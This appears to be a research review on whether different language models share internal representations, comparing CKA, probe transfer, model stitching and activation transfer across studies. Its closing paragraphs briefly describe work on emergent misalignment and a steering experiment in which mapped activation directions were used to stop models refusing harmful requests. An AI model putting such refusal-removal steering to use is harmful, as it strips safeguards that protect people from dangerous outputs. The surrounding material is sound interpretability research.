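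Usama and Chang interpret this as shared information that has almost no causal effect on the models' answers. The larger test supports a narrower conclusion, because the directions they removed predict whether an answer will be right, and a model may not need that information to produce the answer. For example, a signal that a question is easy could predict success without containing the answer. Removing that signal would change little, even if the models shared everything they needed to solve the problem.

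The experiment also did not include the important control of removing an equal number of random directions. Without it, the 5.5% of answers that changed could reflect a small effect specific to the correctness signal, or just the effect of removing that many directions.

### What a fitted map adds

A more direct way to test for shared function is to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. With a linear map, a researcher feeds both models the same texts and finds the matrix W and shift b that minimise

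**Σ ‖W xᵢ + b − yᵢ‖²**

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' vectors for text i. Unlike CKA, the map can stretch some directions and ignore others. The researcher can then train a probe on the second model and apply it to mapped vectors from the first. If the probe still works on new texts, the first model contains the information that it needs, in a form the map can translate.

A transferred probe can work perfectly even when CKA is low. Suppose two models both separate toxic from harmless texts, and this distinction accounts for 5% of each model's variance. The other 95% lies evenly along 100 directions that are unrelated between the models. With many texts, their CKA is 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²/100), or about 0.22. A linear map could still carry the distinction from one model to the other perfectly, because the probe needs only one direction. A probe can also fail to transfer when CKA is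 high, because it may rely on a low-variance direction that hardly affects the score.

Gao (2026), in *Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures*, reports this kind of separation, with moderate similarity and near-perfect transfer. For each sample, the method takes the difference between a model's representations with and without a concept. If D_A and D_B contain these differences for two models, the score is

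**CKA_Δ = CKA(D_A, D_B)**

Subtracting removes what the two versions of a sample have in common, so general similarity between texts contributes less to the score. The method computes the differences separately for each model and requires no training.

Gao tested six kinds of concept, including code versus ordinary language and reasoning versus recall. The new score discriminated significantly in five of them (p ≤ 0.017), where standard CKA could not. In the sixth, safety, it showed only a trend (p = 0.08). All six combined near-perfect transfer with moderate similarity.

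Gao recommends using the score to identify unusual models, not to predict the exact accuracy of a transferred classifier. Gemma was again an outlier, although the score separated it from the other models only moderately well (AUC = 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Gao notes that similarity may increase with scale, but the evidence for this is only one pair of 70B models.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which compares Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, states a similar conclusion in its subtitle, that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer. Researchers who want to reuse a probe should therefore test it rather than choose the model pair with the highest similarity.

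### When a transfer fails

The small LessWrong project that found a debiased CKA of about 0.2 between families also tested whether probes transfer between some of its six models. The author fitted linear maps on the same 10,000 texts and used them to transfer probes for three yes-or-no tasks. The main comparisons were between two Llama models and between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from different families.

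| Test | Llama-3.2-1B to 3B | Gemma and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Is a news article about sport? | 97% | 71.3% |
| Is a text toxic? | 73.9% | 63.6% |
| Is a film review positive? | above chance | about chance |
| Which token comes next? | 58.9% | 4.9% |

A probe trained directly on the larger Llama model scored 98.6% on the sports task and 63.4% on next-token prediction, so transfer within the family preserved most of this performance. In this project, the Llama pair had both a high CKA and strong transfer, while the mixed pair was weak on both.

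The weak transfer between Gemma and Qwen may be due as much to the maps as to differences between the models. A map fitted on the sports task scored only 50.2%, while the map fitted on general text scored 71.3%. Fitting on text from the task should normally help, so the lower score suggests a problem with the fitting.

The next-token result is even harder to interpret. Probes trained directly on Gemma and Qwen predicted the next token correctly 66.8% and 75.3% of the time. If both probes had the same tokens to predict, they would both be right, and therefore agree, at least 42% of the time. Yet the reported ceiling for agreement between the models is 10.3%. The different tokenizers may have left the rows mismatched, in which case a low score is weak evidence against shared function.

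*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found much better transfer between larger models from different families. Between Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUC for five concepts ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. The sentiment probe scored 0.972 after transfer and 0.975 on the original model. On the same kind of task, the LessWrong maps performed at about chance.

The amount of text used to fit the map could account for part of the difference. In a test with Qwen-14B, whose representations have 5,120 coordinates, increasing the sample from about 5,000 rows (one per coordinate) to 76,000 (about 15 per coordinate) raised the mean AUC from 0.763 to 0.873. The LessWrong project had only about four texts per coordinate of Gemma. Procrustes alignment, which allows only a rotation or reflection, stayed below 0.75 in the Qwen-14B test, so being able to stretch directions also seems to matter.

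This kind of test can distinguish trained from untrained models, which ordinary CKA often can't. With randomly initialised models, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for four of the concepts and 0.63 for the fifth, harmful content. The same texts can be close together in the representations of different untrained networks, but these networks mostly lack the concepts that the probes detect.

### Choosing layers by CKA

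If CKA measured functional similarity well, it should help find the layers between which information transfers best. Sudakov and colleagues tested this while studying maps between many layers at once. They took seven instruction-tuned models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of models on about 1,000 conversations. They then tested the maps on 300 new prompts.

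Their method, MATCHA, reconstructs each layer of the target model from a weighted mix of all the source model's layers. The weights depend on the prompt, so the same target layer can draw on different source layers for different prompts. A second map, shared across layers, converts this mix to the target's width and coordinates. For comparison, the researchers replaced the learned layer weights with fixed ones based on either relative depth or CKA.

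| Layer map | Correct retrieval, similar sizes | Correct retrieval, small to large | Probe AUC, similar sizes | Probe AUC, small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 83.3% | 80.8% | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | 72.7% | 68.6% | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| CKA | 54.4% | 56.7% | 0.549 | 0.597 |

In both the retrieval and probe tests, choosing layers by CKA worked worse than matching them by relative depth. Retrieval is correct when a mapped vector's nearest neighbour is the target model's actual vector for the same prompt. The probes detect false answers to trivia questions.

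The comparison is somewhat unfair to CKA because Sudakov and colleagues turned the scores into weights with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. With a standard softmax, a layer with a CKA of 0.9 gets only 1.35 times the weight of one with 0.6. The result is close to an average over all the model's layers, which obscures any match CKA found. Using only the layer with the highest CKA would be a fairer test, although several layers often have nearly identical scores.

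The learned maps also suggest that searching for a single matching layer is too simple. Retrieval was substantially worse when MATCHA could use only one source layer per target layer. It improved as more layers were allowed, and the full mix worked best. The learned maps helped most between families, where relative depth is a less reliable guide.

### Joining two models

Stitching is a more demanding test than transferring a probe. It runs the first layers of one model, converts the activations with a fitted map and feeds them into the remaining layers of another. The second model has to continue the computation from vectors it didn't produce.

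In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined two models of different designs, the recurrent RWKV-4-Raven-7B and the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. The pair was a favourable case because both models have 32 layers of width 4,096, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. They left both models unchanged and trained only a small nonlinear network as an adapter between them. They tested the combinations on two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

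| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| First 5 layers of Pythia, last 27 of RWKV | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| First 17 layers of Pythia, last 15 of RWKV | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| First 5 layers of RWKV, last 27 of Pythia | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| First 17 layers of RWKV, last 15 of Pythia | 48.6% | 54.5% |
| First 5 layers of Pythia, then straight to its output | 26.8% | 30.5% |

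Guessing would give about 25%, so every combination worked to some extent. The last row is a control showing that Pythia's first five layers can hardly answer the questions alone, so RWKV's layers must be using the converted activations to help answer them.

Linear CKA was low even though transfer worked. It averaged 0.05 between layers in the same position and 0.03 between all other pairs, yet a direct linear map explained about half of the variance in the other model's activations on new text. This difference may be because Kotama and colleagues computed CKA on the original activations but gave every coordinate equal variance before fitting the maps. A few extreme coordinates could have dominated CKA without affecting the maps much. Computing CKA on the rescaled activations would test this explanation.

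The stitched models, whose adapter was trained only on instructions and replies, did much worse on ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles, the best combination had a perplexity of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia (lower perplexity means better prediction). A linear map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced the perplexity to 21.7, so part of the failure came from the adapter rather than from a lack of shared information.

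A working stitch doesn't prove that the two models represent the same information. Kotama and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues, who successfully stitched networks trained on different tasks, including one for images and one for birdsong. A flexible map trained on the final task can learn to produce whatever input the second network needs. The RWKV–Pythia adapter avoided the most obvious form of this problem because it was trained only to reconstruct and align activations, not to answer questions.

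### Reading one model through another's output layer

A narrower kind of stitching replaces only the output layer, which turns the final representation into predictions. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted linear maps between the final representations of 34 pairs of models, then used the maps to pass one model's activations to the other's output layer. Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3-8B's output layer scored 68% on 100 MMLU questions, compared with 70% for Qwen alone and 58% for Llama alone. The reverse combination scored only 48%.

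Qwen combined with Llama's output layer beat Llama because Qwen had already done nearly all the computation. This is good evidence that the final representations can be translated, but it doesn't show that the models reach them in similar ways. Shared tokens also seem to matter. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the generated text correlated at 0.898 with how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position.

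Gorbett and Jana also tried maps at earlier layers of Qwen and Llama, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The combinations answered 0% of the questions correctly at all three depths. They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers and is not evidence of shared reasoning.

That conclusion may be too strong. The procedure sends the mapped vectors to the target model's output layer, and the paper doesn't mention running the target's remaining blocks first. Without those blocks, even a perfect map from a middle layer would probably fail, because the output layer is trained on the final block's output. Kotama and colleagues did run the remaining blocks, and their stitches worked from early and middle layers.

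Gorbett and Jana report that all their maps fitted the training data to machine precision, which would make the failure at middle layers more striking. But they used about 1.55 million pairs of tokens, and the map has only about 4,000 adjustable numbers for each output coordinate, so an almost exact fit is very unlikely unless the two models' activations are almost exactly linearly related. The reported figure may instead measure how accurately the computer solved the fitting equations. The middle-layer result would be more informative if they also reported the fit on new text and a control using the target's own middle-layer vectors.

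### Changing what another model writes

The strictest test is whether an activation from one model can change another's behaviour in a specific way. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared three stages using the same decoder-only models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B). He set the success criteria before running the tests.

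| From and to | Correct retrieval from mapped vectors | Effect of the correct activation | Effect of a wrong activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Phi | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The models' middle-layer CKA was between 0.16 and 0.42. In the retrieval test, a small network mapped one model's vector for a question into the other model's space. Of 20 candidates, the one nearest the mapped vector was the right question about half the time, compared with 5% by chance. An untrained mapping network scored 5 to 15%.

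Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the mapped vector into the middle of the second model while that model generated text from a neutral prompt. The percentages in the last two columns show how often the resulting text was closest to the source question. Only the transfer from Qwen to Phi had a significant effect (p = 0.047 after correction for three tests). Successful retrieval therefore didn't guarantee that the second model could use the vector.

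The one positive result is fragile. It rests on 7 successes in 30 trials, which are not fully independent because they repeat the same ten questions three times. Phi's text was also usually about a related topic rather than the question itself. For example, after receiving the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi wrote about the area of a triangle. The failures with Mistral are also hard to interpret, because the choice of layer, the compression of the model's weights or the lack of instruction tuning could have caused them.

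*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports more consistent effects between models trained on different languages. When activations from one model were inserted directly into another, without any map, the predictions changed in ways that matched the meaning. This is surprising because separately trained models have no obvious reason to use the same coordinates. Identical starting weights might explain the result, and repeating the test with different random starts would help check this.

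Any such experiment needs a control for changes unrelated to the transferred information. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) illustrates why. It studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers looked for a direction in each model's activations that would suppress this behaviour, then used linear maps to transfer these directions between four model families.

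Within a model, the right direction changed 21 to 51 of 115 responses, while random directions of the same size changed at most two. Between models, the mapped directions reduced one symptom, unwanted code in answers, by 13 to 46 percentage points, but random and orthogonal directions reduced it by about as much. The mapped directions therefore changed the second model's behaviour, but there is no evidence from this experiment that the particular direction mattered.

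The same question applies to the steering experiment by Sudakov and colleagues, who used mapped directions to stop models from refusing harmful requests. The MATCHA map outperformed the others on all three sets of requests, which suggests that the quality of the map matters. The experiment mainly compared mapped directions with no steering and with a direction made for the model itself. Sending random directions of the same size through the map would show how much of the effect depends on information that the two models share.
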